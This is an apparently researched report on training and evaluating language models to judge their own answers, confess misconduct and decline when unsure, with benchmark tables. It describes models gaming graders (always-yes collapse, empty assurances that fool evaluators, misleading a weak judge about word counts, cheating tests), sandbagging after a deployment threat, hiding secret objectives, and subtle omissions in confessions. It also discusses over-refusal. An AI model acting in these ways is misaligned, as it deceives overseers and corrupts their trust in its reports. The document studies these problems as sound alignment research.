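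However, the reward distorts the verdicts. If an attempt has probability p of being correct, marking it "Correct" earns p points on average, and this is the better choice whenever p is above one third. A model that maximizes this reward will therefore mark an answer "Correct" even when it thinks the answer has a 60% chance of being wrong. This happens because an accurate verdict adds 0.5 points to a correct answer but only 0.25 to a wrong one. Equal bonuses would raise the threshold to one half.

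The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Training | Problems solved | Accurate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Solving only | 24.0% | 26.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | RISE | 24.4% | 74.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | FABSVer | 26.6% | 79.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | Solving only | 41.7% | 46.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | RISE | 42.9% | 69.2% |
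| 7 billion parameters | FABSVer | 44.1% | 73.7% |

Neither method made the models worse at solving problems. FABSVer needed 51% to 71% of RISE's training time, because the model doesn't have to produce a second response for each check. FABSVer's lead in solving problems is less certain, because Pan, Bao and colleagues also changed the KL penalty by regularly replacing the reference model with the current one. Without that change, their larger model solved 42.6% of the problems, about the same as RISE.

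### When one verdict is nearly always right

A model's verdicts on its own answers can be mostly accurate even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so the large improvement in the verdict figures may not reflect better judgment. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and marks every answer "Correct". Then 90% of its verdicts are accurate, but they don't help a reader identify the ten wrong answers.

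Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get ten wrong. The first judges every answer "Correct", so 90% of its verdicts are accurate. The second catches five of its wrong answers but mistakenly rejects eight correct ones, so only 87% of its verdicts are accurate. A reward for accurate verdicts would favour the first model, even though the second model's warnings are useful because 38% of the answers it rejects are wrong, compared with 10% of all its answers. When every accurate verdict earns the same bonus, "Correct" is the best verdict on any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right. A proper scoring rule avoids this by also rewarding a model for distinguishing answers that have a 60% chance of being right from those that have a 95% chance.

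Pan, Bao and colleagues saw that early in training, the model called nearly all its answers correct, so its reward for judging them rose only because the answers were improving. They call this free-riding. The model's judgments began to improve separately once progress on the answers slowed.

Hard problems create the opposite imbalance. A model that solves few of them can judge its answers accurately by calling them all wrong. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports that about 75% of the solutions in the training data were wrong and that the verifier quickly learned to reject nearly every solution.

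A fair test is therefore whether a model's verdicts are more accurate than the better of the two fixed verdicts. This table makes that comparison for the 7-billion-parameter FABSVer model:

| Test set | Problems solved | Accurate verdicts | Best fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.4% | 88.3% | 77.4% ("Correct") |
| AMC 2023 | 53.1% | 76.9% | 53.1% ("Correct") |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0% | 70.1% | 59.0% ("Incorrect") |
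| Minerva | 35.4% | 47.5% | 64.6% ("Incorrect") |
| AIME 2024 | 13.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% ("Incorrect") |

The model can clearly judge its answers on the first three sets. On AIME 2024, its score of 85.8% is no better than it would get by rejecting every answer, and on Minerva its score is much worse than that baseline.

The smaller models' averages call for the same caution. After training only on solving, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts were accurate about as often as its answers, which suggests that it nearly always said "Correct". RISE raised the accuracy of its verdicts to 74.5%, but rejecting every answer would have scored about 76%. RISE's verdicts on MATH500 still showed real skill. They were 75.9% accurate, while giving the same verdict every time would have scored at most 54.6%.

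### Balancing the examples

The usual remedy is to train on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, which fixed the problem in *Critique to Verify*. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, balanced every batch this way and skipped questions that the model always got wrong. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, kept all the answers but gave more weight to whichever kind was rarer. (Their model doesn't write a verdict. They read one from the probability it gives to a particular unused token at the end of its answer.)

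Balancing the training data, so that correct and wrong answers carry equal total weight, prevents a model from earning a high reward by always giving the same verdict, but it also changes what the model's scores mean. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are correct. Each wrong answer then counts nine times as much as a correct one. If the model learns the balanced task perfectly, it gives an answer with an 80% chance of being correct a score of about 0.31, so a cutoff of one half would reject that answer. The score can still rank answers from most to least reliable, but a user can't read it as a probability without correcting for the balancing.

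Chen and colleagues also found that training a model to check answers can improve its solving. They trained models to check their own answers, with no reward for solving problems, and compared them with models trained only to solve. Across six sets of problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 21.7% accuracy when trained to check and 20.2% when trained to solve. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% and 38.9%, respectively, and its solutions were about a quarter as long after training to check. When the researchers inserted mistakes into partly finished solutions, models trained to check recovered more often, which may explain why they needed less text.

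However, the solving-only training may have been a weak comparison. After it, the larger model's accuracy on MATH500 was 70.9%, while Liu and colleagues measured 73.8% for the same model before any such training, though with different test settings.

Alternating between the two kinds of practice gave the best average results, 22.7% for the smaller model and 40.3% for the larger. Mixing both into each training step gave 21.1% and 37.2%. As with confidence numbers, a model can learn to answer and to assess its answers without a joint reward.

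### When the verdict is the whole reward

All these methods depend on an answer key or on experts' grades. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) introduces a method, RLME, that needs neither. An evaluator model reads a question and an answer, then receives a meta-question such as "Is the answer correct?". The reward for the answer is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gives to "Yes". The evaluator can be a separate model or the one being trained.

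On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with itself as the evaluator at first closely matched a model trained with the correct answers. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. Using a frozen copy of the model as the evaluator made little difference. The approach relies on checking an answer being easier than solving the problem, so that better answers usually receive higher scores.

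This reward does not distinguish a correct answer from one that only looks correct. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to add empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion. The reward favours sounding certain over refusing, since an evaluator is unlikely to call "I don't know" a correct answer.

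Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the same tricks worked on most of them. Showing the evaluator the correct answers to a few of the training questions did help. With 10% of the answers known, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. Rare checks may also be effective because the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes". Suppose a persuasive phrase raises that probability from 0.90 to 0.99, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the evaluator instead detects that the answer is wrong and lowers the probability to 0.001, the reward falls by 6.8, about 70 times as much.

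The choice of meta-question also affects what a model learns. In another experiment, the training prompts included the correct answer, and the test prompts included a random one. Models trained with an answer key, or with the meta-question "Is the answer correct?", learned to justify whatever answer the prompt supplied. A model trained with a meta-question about whether the reasoning led logically to its conclusion solved more than 80% of the test problems despite the misleading answers.

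Rentschler and Roberts also combined an answer key with a question about whether the supplied text supported the answer. On FaithEval, which tests whether models follow a text that contradicts common knowledge, accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for the answer key alone. But average accuracy on the kinds of questions used in training fell from 62.1% to 57.0%. They therefore recommend using meta-questions alongside known answers where those are available.

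Self-evaluation is riskier still if training also changes how the model judges. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) split instructions into checklists and had a model judge whether its response met each item. They then used those judgements to train the model both to write responses and to judge them. The model could raise its reward by judging more leniently, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". To stabilize training, they gave the judge examples with known verdicts, repeated earlier examples, and penalized it for approving checklist items that the response had failed.

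## Training runs that reward an honest account separately from the answer

Dash and colleagues' model could increase its reward by approving its own work, because its verdicts set the reward for its answers. OpenAI's confessions method, published in December 2025, removes that connection by scoring the model's confession, a report on its own conduct, separately from its answer.

### How confession training works

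OpenAI used the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models. Training has four steps:

1. The model answers a request. A grader scores the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and this score trains the answer.
2. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer and not from the user, asks for a report on that answer.
3. The model writes the report described earlier, with its list of requirements, its assessment of the answer and its uncertainties.
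4. A judge model scores the report on whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered. This score trains the report and nothing else.

Rewarding the report separately from the answer removes the incentive to give a worse answer because it is easier to report on. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task, and success earns 1 point. The model often misjudges whether it succeeded, so its reports on real attempts score 0.6 on average. A blank answer is easy to describe accurately, so the report on it scores 1.

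| | Real attempt | Blank answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for the answer | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average score for the report | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 1 |

A joint reward trains the answer on the sum, which favours leaving it blank. With separate rewards, only the first row trains the answer, so trying is better. The same holds for any positive chance of success, however generously the judge scores reports. A joint reward needs a carefully chosen balance between its two parts, but a separate reward doesn't. (DCPO separates the rewards for answers and confidence numbers in the same way, and RISE does so for verdicts.)

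A separately rewarded report does nothing to improve the answer. A model whose answers are rewarded only for correctness would still guess a stranger's birthday, and could then earn a second reward for reporting that it had guessed. Barak and colleagues compare confessions to an anonymous tip line where the model collects a reward for turning itself in and keeps whatever the misconduct earned. If a developer lowered an answer's reward because of faults the model admitted in its report, the model would again have a reason to hide them.

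A commenter on the follow-up post by Barak, Wu and colleagues suggested using confessions indirectly, as bug reports about the training tasks. If confessions show that a test is easy to cheat, the developer can fix the test without penalizing the response that revealed the problem.

### What the trained model admitted

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating, inventing facts and breaking instructions. These tasks differed from those used in training. On average across the tests, the model misbehaved without admitting it in 4.4% of cases.

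That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The model failed to report about 9% of its faults if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and about 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake.

In another run, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the reports. The tasks required sentences with set word counts, as in the earlier example of the letter, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to label its sentences with the required counts, so the judge caught fewer and fewer sentences of the wrong length. The reports still became more accurate during training, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure to comply.

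Barak and colleagues give the example of a programming task so hard that a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating therefore earns more reward than trying to solve the task. When the model then reports what it did, denying the cheat might also fool the judge half of the time, but a model that admits cheating can point to the evidence. If the judge accepts a true admission more than half of the time, admitting earns more than denying, even though the judge can sometimes be fooled.

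In January 2026, Barak and colleagues published results from a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made its reports more likely to identify a specific requirement it had broken and less likely to express only uncertainty. When it had not misbehaved, training made little difference because most reports were already right.

Reports appeared to get worse on one test, which concerned deliberate failure. The model took an exam after reading that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. In most of the reports that the judge marked as failures, the model admitted to wrong answers but not to giving them to keep its score down. In the later discussion, Barak and colleagues agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. Finding out why usually takes another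 experiment, such as giving the model the same exam without the threat. This limits how well a confession could expose confidence reward hacking, since a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like a mistake.

### Did the model become more honest or more thorough?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that these results show an improvement in honesty. Before the confession training, the model already confessed fairly well when asked, and the training improved its reports only slightly. OpenAI added the confessions to ordinary training tasks, which gave the model no obvious reason to lie in its reports, so there may have been little dishonesty to correct. The test tasks tempted the model to misbehave in its answers, but it is unclear whether they also gave it a reason to lie in its reports.

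The analysis of errors supports this argument. OpenAI's team found no deliberate omissions in the trained model's reports. When Marks asked for the same analysis of the untrained model, Gabriel Wu of the OpenAI team said they had found none there either. If the model wasn't deliberately hiding its faults before training, training can't have stopped it from doing so. Marks's best guess is that the trained model wrote more thorough reports.

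Marks first suspected that the model was merely learning its judge's preferences. He withdrew that explanation after Wu pointed out that the judge had different instructions in the tests. In training, it scored a report's general accuracy, but in the tests it checked for a particular kind of misbehaviour. Wu added that the training judge seemed to score longer reports higher, which may have taught the model to write more, and a longer report has more chances to mention the misbehaviour being tested for.

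Boaz Barak, the January post's first author, accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that the tests were not chosen to induce dishonest confessions and that the untrained model already confessed well. But he considered the trained model's reports better and more precise, and wanted to learn more by training on a larger scale. He was less interested in teaching a model to lie in its confessions and then removing the habit. Wu did not rule out an improvement in honesty, and argued that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest.

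Someone who only wants to know what is wrong with an answer can mostly ignore the difference. But it matters for predicting whether a model will report a fault it has a reason to conceal, because a thorough model could still leave the fault out.

Wu's strongest example was the run with the weak judge. Nobody trained that model to lie, but it learned to mislead the judge in its answers while its confessions became more accurate. However, OpenAI did not repeat the run without the reward for confessions, so the improvement may have had another cause. Wu expected confessions to have been much less accurate without that reward. Another reply from the OpenAI side predicted that the accuracy of confessions would have stayed flat.

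Marks thought the rise to nearly 100% might have happened without confession training. He had seen signs in unpublished experiments that a model that learns to cheat can also get better at recognising cheating. If he is right, the rise is not evidence that confession training works. The OpenAI researchers said they would consider doing the missing run but could not promise it because it was technically awkward.

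### Teaching a model to lie before teaching it to admit

Marks also drew on two projects that trained models to give honest self-reports by imitation, without a reward. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer correctly in half of the examples and incorrectly in the other half. The model then learned to say truthfully whether its answer was right.

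They tested it on four long tasks in which the model had a secret objective and orders not to reveal it. In one task, it had to book every flight with American Airlines although other flights were much cheaper. When asked directly afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret objective. After the training, the model nearly always did, and when it had no secret objective, it falsely admitted to one no more than 1% of the time. Here too, the training did not change the model's conduct, and it was just as likely as before to carry out the secret objective.

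The result depended on training the wrong answers as well as the admissions. When Li and colleagues placed the wrong answers in the conversation and trained only the admissions, the model detected its hidden objective far less often on two of the four tasks and gave no details of it on any task. Marks, who had heard about this result before publication, described the remaining effect as roughly zero, which is accurate for the details but slightly too strong for detection.

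His explanation is that training can make a model more honest only in situations where it would otherwise have been dishonest. GPT-4.1 already reported accurately on wrong answers that others had written for it, so there was nothing to correct. Li and colleagues similarly explain that teaching the model to lie created a dishonest habit, which training it to admit its wrong answers could then correct. When they trained the model to give wrong answers but not to admit them, the accuracy of its self-reports fell from 99% to 72%, where random guessing would give 50%.

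Some of the admissions may also show disobedience rather than honesty. The order to keep the objective secret was a system instruction, and training on wrong answers made the model worse at obeying system instructions in general, with compliance on a separate test falling from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but doubt that it explains most of it.

Another of their experiments used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. The model usually gave the same wrong answer each time, which suggests that it believed that answer. Training it to call the answer false, in line with the answer key, barely improved its honesty on the secret-objective tasks. Training it to call the answer true, in line with what it seemed to believe, restored much of the improvement. Scoring self-reports against an answer key rewards accuracy, which differs from honesty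 when the model is sincerely mistaken.

### An output reserved for honesty

A confession might also work by giving the model a separate output where the habits learned from ordinary answers do not apply. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, including Marks (2025), tested a similar idea in five settings where Anthropic's Claude models make false statements despite evidence that they have the correct information. In one setting, Claude picks the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when the user mentions a harmful purpose. In another, the researchers had trained the model to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password.

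The most effective training used examples unrelated to these settings. The models read instructions that encouraged deception, then practised answering honestly when asked about them. This raised the average share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Training on ordinary text, code or instructions had less effect, so the improvement did not come only from the models forgetting how to lie.

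Wang and colleagues then tried to confine honest behaviour to responses inside a special marker. In some versions they used a distinctive writing style inside the marker, and in others they trained the model to lie outside it. None of these versions did better than training the model to be honest everywhere. The model still sometimes lied inside the marker, and the honesty training also made its ordinary responses more honest.

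This is evidence against assuming that a separate reward creates separate habits, but the experiments differ from OpenAI's in important ways. Wang and colleagues used imitation, and three of their five models had been specially trained to lie or conceal something. Casademunt and colleagues (2026) warn that such artificial cases may not resemble dishonesty that arises naturally, and they study Qwen3 models that often give false answers on politically sensitive subjects in China. Barak remained cautiously optimistic about the separate output. Marks also thought it should be possible to make one work, and suggested asking for the same confession as a normal reply to a follow-up question, which would show whether the special format matters.

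The password experiment shows that honesty training can sometimes improve answers too. With the best combination of training and prompting, the model recovered 58% of its unlocked performance without the password. Honesty training may therefore help when a model knows the answer but withholds it, although it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

### Separate rewards with shared parameters

A separate reward prevents the model from gaining by changing its answer, but training the report still changes parameters that produce the answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' experiments had the same weakness. *Spilling the Beans* is an extreme example, because its training data taught the model to answer wrongly. On new questions similar to those in training, the model gave false answers 39% of the time and was 96% accurate in reporting whether they were true. However, its performance on three difficult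 benchmarks did not fall significantly.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this problem by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. The adapter is off while the model writes its answer, so training the reporter cannot affect the answer.

Li and colleagues also tested having the original GPT-4.1 do the tasks while the fine-tuned copy answered questions about the transcripts. On the most direct question about hidden objectives, the copy's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.90, compared with 0.98 when the fine-tuned model did both jobs. The copy also revealed fewer details about the objectives. Complete separation kept the fine-tuning from affecting the task answers but, at least in this experiment, made the reports somewhat worse.

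### Admitting to everything

When the answer and the report are rewarded separately, a model can't gain by failing on purpose, but it might still gain by admitting to faults its answer doesn't have. Suppose an answer meets nine of ten requirements. If a judge checks only whether the report lists the broken requirement, a report that lists all ten as broken would get full marks. OpenAI's judge also scores the accuracy of the report's assessment of each requirement, so the nine false admissions should lower the report's score.

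Whether models admit to faults they don't have depends on the judge, which has no labels showing what the model did. The judge can easily check a false claim to have missed a word count, but a vague admission that the tone may have been wrong is much harder to refute. OpenAI describes the errors in its confessions as typically benign and due to honest confusion. Wu said that false admissions became slightly more common on certain tests. That is far from admitting to everything, but it would fit the judge's apparent preference for longer reports.

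Even a moderate rate of false confessions can make a model's confessions much less useful. Suppose one answer in twenty breaks a rule and the model confesses to every violation. If it also falsely confesses on 1% of its other answers, 84% of its confessions are true. If it falsely confesses on 20% of those answers, only 21% of its confessions are true.

False confession rates can differ widely between models even without confession training. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits that nobody had trained into them, including tendencies to invent citations and to promote themselves. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on no more than 2.5%. A developer therefore needs to measure false confessions for each model before relying on its reports.

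A detailed confession can be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted behaviour produced a specific confession about maximizing user engagement and data collection. The details of the confession largely followed the wording of the question.

False admissions in the training data also do harm. Li and colleagues reversed 10% of the self-reports in their examples, so the model practised denying some real errors and admitting some it had not made. The model then became less likely to reveal its hidden objectives.

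### When concealment earns more

The argument that admitting is easier than lying works best for obvious faults. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues described a case where it fails. Suppose a model cheats so subtly that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing if the report leaves it out. If the report explains the cheat, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking the report as inaccurate. The model would then get a higher reward on average by admitting a few minor faults and omitting the serious one.

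Barak and colleagues replied that they impose a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or judgement call, and are exploring ways to give the judge more computing power than the model. In the commenter's example, the penalty for a detected omission would have to exceed 50 times the loss from a misinterpreted admission. A better judge seems the more promising remedy, because it could detect more omissions and interpret more admissions correctly.

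Another commenter proposed that developers plant known cheats in training tasks, so that the judge could reward admissions it would not otherwise have understood. This would work only if the habit of admitting cheats carried over to ones the developers did not know about, and a model might learn to recognise the planted ones.

A model may also be honest only where it expects a reward for honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave versions of an OpenAI model from the o3 line different beliefs about what a grader rewards. In one test, the model could complete a programming task only by breaking a promise. A version from late in reinforcement learning broke its promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. An earlier version was much less sensitive to these beliefs.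 The experiment did not involve confessions, but a model trained to confess for a reward could develop the same dependence. Barak and colleagues hope to make honest confession a reflex, whether or not the model thinks it is in training.

Other training can also make a model less willing to confess. *AuditBench* (2026) built models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and trained them not to admit it. The models then confessed less often, even when asked questions they had not seen in training. A separate reward for honesty prevents penalties for admissions only during the training that uses it, so a later stage that penalizes them could undo the effect.

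## What evaluations of released models show about guessing and declining

The training experiments compared models trained with known rewards. Developers seldom publish the reward functions used to train released models, so outsiders usually see only the models' answers. Benchmarks that count correct, wrong and declined answers separately still show how often these models guess, and how much their ranking depends on whether wrong answers lose points.

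### How common benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that this favours models that guess if benchmarks count declining to answer as a failure.

The ten benchmarks in the survey came from four prominent leaderboards. Two of these, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks and have three in common. The others are SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

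Even WildBench, the one benchmark that can give credit for abstaining, may favour guessing. It grades replies to real users on a 10-point scale, with 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors. "I don't know" may therefore score lower than an invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination, since a model can get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrong with a confidence of 0.

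The survey covers only headline leaderboards, so it doesn't show that all benchmarks penalize abstention. HELM's wider collection, for example, includes BBQ, a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer.

Two OpenAI models show how much the grading can matter. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, without saying how they would score the answers. The last two columns apply two scoring rules to the results:

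| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than the other model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer reverses the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, a model that refused every question would score higher than both.

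### What happens when the question states the penalty

Kalai and colleagues also tested their proposal to state the scoring rule in each question. They told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that only correct answers earned credit and instructed both models to always guess. GPT-5-mini then declined just 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

GPT-5-mini therefore attempted about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about 6 more right. Its earlier refusals were mostly sensible, since it had roughly a 9% chance of answering those questions correctly.

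In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested four larger models with and without a consistency check. With the check, the model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table gives average scores out of 100 when the question did not mention the scoring rule.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | With check, no penalty | With check, penalty of 1 |
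|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 43 | 61 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 5 | 42 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 2 | 36 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 7 | 34 | 14 |

Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last on accuracy but second under a penalty of 1, because it declined about a third of the questions. The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises its score under the penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

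Stating the penalty also helped without the check. GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 5 to 18, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. But when the instructions set the break-even accuracy at 75% or 90%, all four models still answered too often. Without the check, they scored lower than they would have by refusing every question.

With no penalty and an instruction to guess, the version with the check was also slightly more accurate than the version without it. This result is less direct evidence about the original check, because Kalai and colleagues changed the check for that condition. When the model's answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining.

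### Objections to changing the benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to adjust to penalties stated in tests without learning to judge how serious a mistake would be in ordinary use. Sorting responses into correct, wrong and declined also leaves no category for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1912".

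Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, agrees that benchmarks should give credit for abstaining but argues that this would not be enough. New grading rules directly affect which models developers choose to release. They affect the training reward only where developers also train on the benchmark's questions, and they don't change how serious a mistake is in medical or legal use.

Ravikumar also thinks that training aimed at honesty has already narrowed the gap in released models, even though the dominant benchmarks still give no credit for declining to answer. If so, developers can make models guess less without waiting for the benchmarks to change.

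### How recent models rank with and without a penalty

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. The test's main result is a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy.

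The next table shows scores for two models tested on the original version and two tested on the revision. Scores are comparable only within each pair.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (original) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 57 | 20 | −54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (original) | 55% | 22% | 23% | 55 | 33 | −11 |
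| Claude Fable 5.1 (revision) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (revision) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

For the first three models, the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures follow from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. If a is the share of correct answers, then a − 0.11(1 − a) = 0.54, so a is about 0.59. (The figures are rounded.)

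The ranking changes in both pairs. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis placed GPT-5.5 first on accuracy but third on net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. (Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy comes from Artificial Analysis's March results.) A penalty of about 0.13 is enough to put Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-5.5.

Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.54. Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct one does good. The scores with a penalty of 3 are only a rough guide, because a model told about that penalty might have declined more questions.

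Much of the recent progress in successive Google models seems to come from declining to answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of the original questions correctly and at least 36% wrongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many correctly but only 22% wrongly, and Gemini 4 Carbon answered 59% of the harder, revised set correctly and 5% wrongly. Wrong answers fell much more than correct answers rose, although the accuracies probably understate Carbon's knowledge because its questions were harder.

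A low hallucination rate alone can be misleading, because a model that refuses every question has a rate of 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the original benchmark, at 1%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest on the revised version, at 4%. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly and must have declined or only partly answered about half.

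Developers have published some similar figures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult factual questions. The model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong and a net score of about 33. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, its score would be about −21. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly.

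### Guessing too much and declining too much

Guessing too much is the more common failure in these figures. Only four of the first 40 models tested on AA-Omniscience had a net score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The four larger models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment also guessed too much when the instructions asked for at least 75% confidence, so their errors can't be explained only as a sensible response to an unstated scoring rule.

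Hallucination rates already differed widely between developers in the launch results from Artificial Analysis (2025), where Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was 28%, less than a third of the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Declining too much is harder to detect, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. Telling the model to guess is one way to find out. When Kalai and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.5, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 37% to 46%. Without that instruction, it had declined about 33% of the questions, so it could apparently have answered at least a quarter of those correctly.

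Whether that counts as declining too much depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the refusals lower the model's score by 9 points. With a penalty of 1, the model scores higher on average by declining a question it has a one-in-four chance of answering correctly.

The choice of questions also makes guessing more visible. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both concentrate on difficult factual questions, and Anthropic ran its factual tests without web search. Someone who asks easier questions, or lets the model look things up, could see far fewer wrong answers and might find unnecessary refusals a bigger problem.

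### Reasoning models and questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones.

Models with extra training in reasoning were 24% worse at abstaining on average, even on mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained on. Rewarding only correct answers could explain this, because a model trained only on solvable problems is never rewarded for recognising an unsolvable one.

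But the evidence for that explanation is weak. Ravikumar notes that the 24% is an average over just two pairs of models, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary one. The two versions in a pair may also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. All 20 models are now more than a year old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Ravikumar describes a more controlled experiment from 2026. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on GSM8K, which involves no tools, and the models became more likely to call tools that were unavailable or unsuitable for the task. Training a model to always produce a number may therefore make it less likely to decline in quite different situations.

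Reasoning models may also detect that a question has no answer and still give one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that such models could distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, even when their replies did not indicate this. If that is right, a better reward for abstaining could help these models decline problems they already detect as unsolvable.

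### Why an abstention rate doesn't reveal a reward

A model can decline more or less often without any change to its training reward. A single instruction to guess reduced GPT-5-mini's refusals from 63% to 1.5%. The consistency check, also without training, raised GPT-5's refusals from about 7% to 44% and cut its wrong answers from about 44% to 14%.

Google could therefore have reduced its models' wrong answers with a penalty during training, with worked examples of admitting ignorance, or with a check on finished answers. Benchmark grading may also have contributed. In September 2026, AA-Omniscience was one of ten tests in Artificial Analysis' general ranking of models, which gave developers a reason to reduce wrong answers. The published scores don't show which of these explanations apply.

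Predicting a model's behaviour from its reward is equally unsafe. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the same exploitable reward made one model stop answering mathematics problems while another kept solving most of them.

Developers rarely say publicly how they reward abstaining. DeepSeek published its reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but none of the benchmark figures above are for that model. Anthropic uses a net score to evaluate its models, but it may train them differently.

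OpenAI comes closest to a general policy. The December 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, call this ranking vague because it has no numbers. It would fit a reward that encourages a model to answer when it is 1% sure or one that requires it to be 99% sure.
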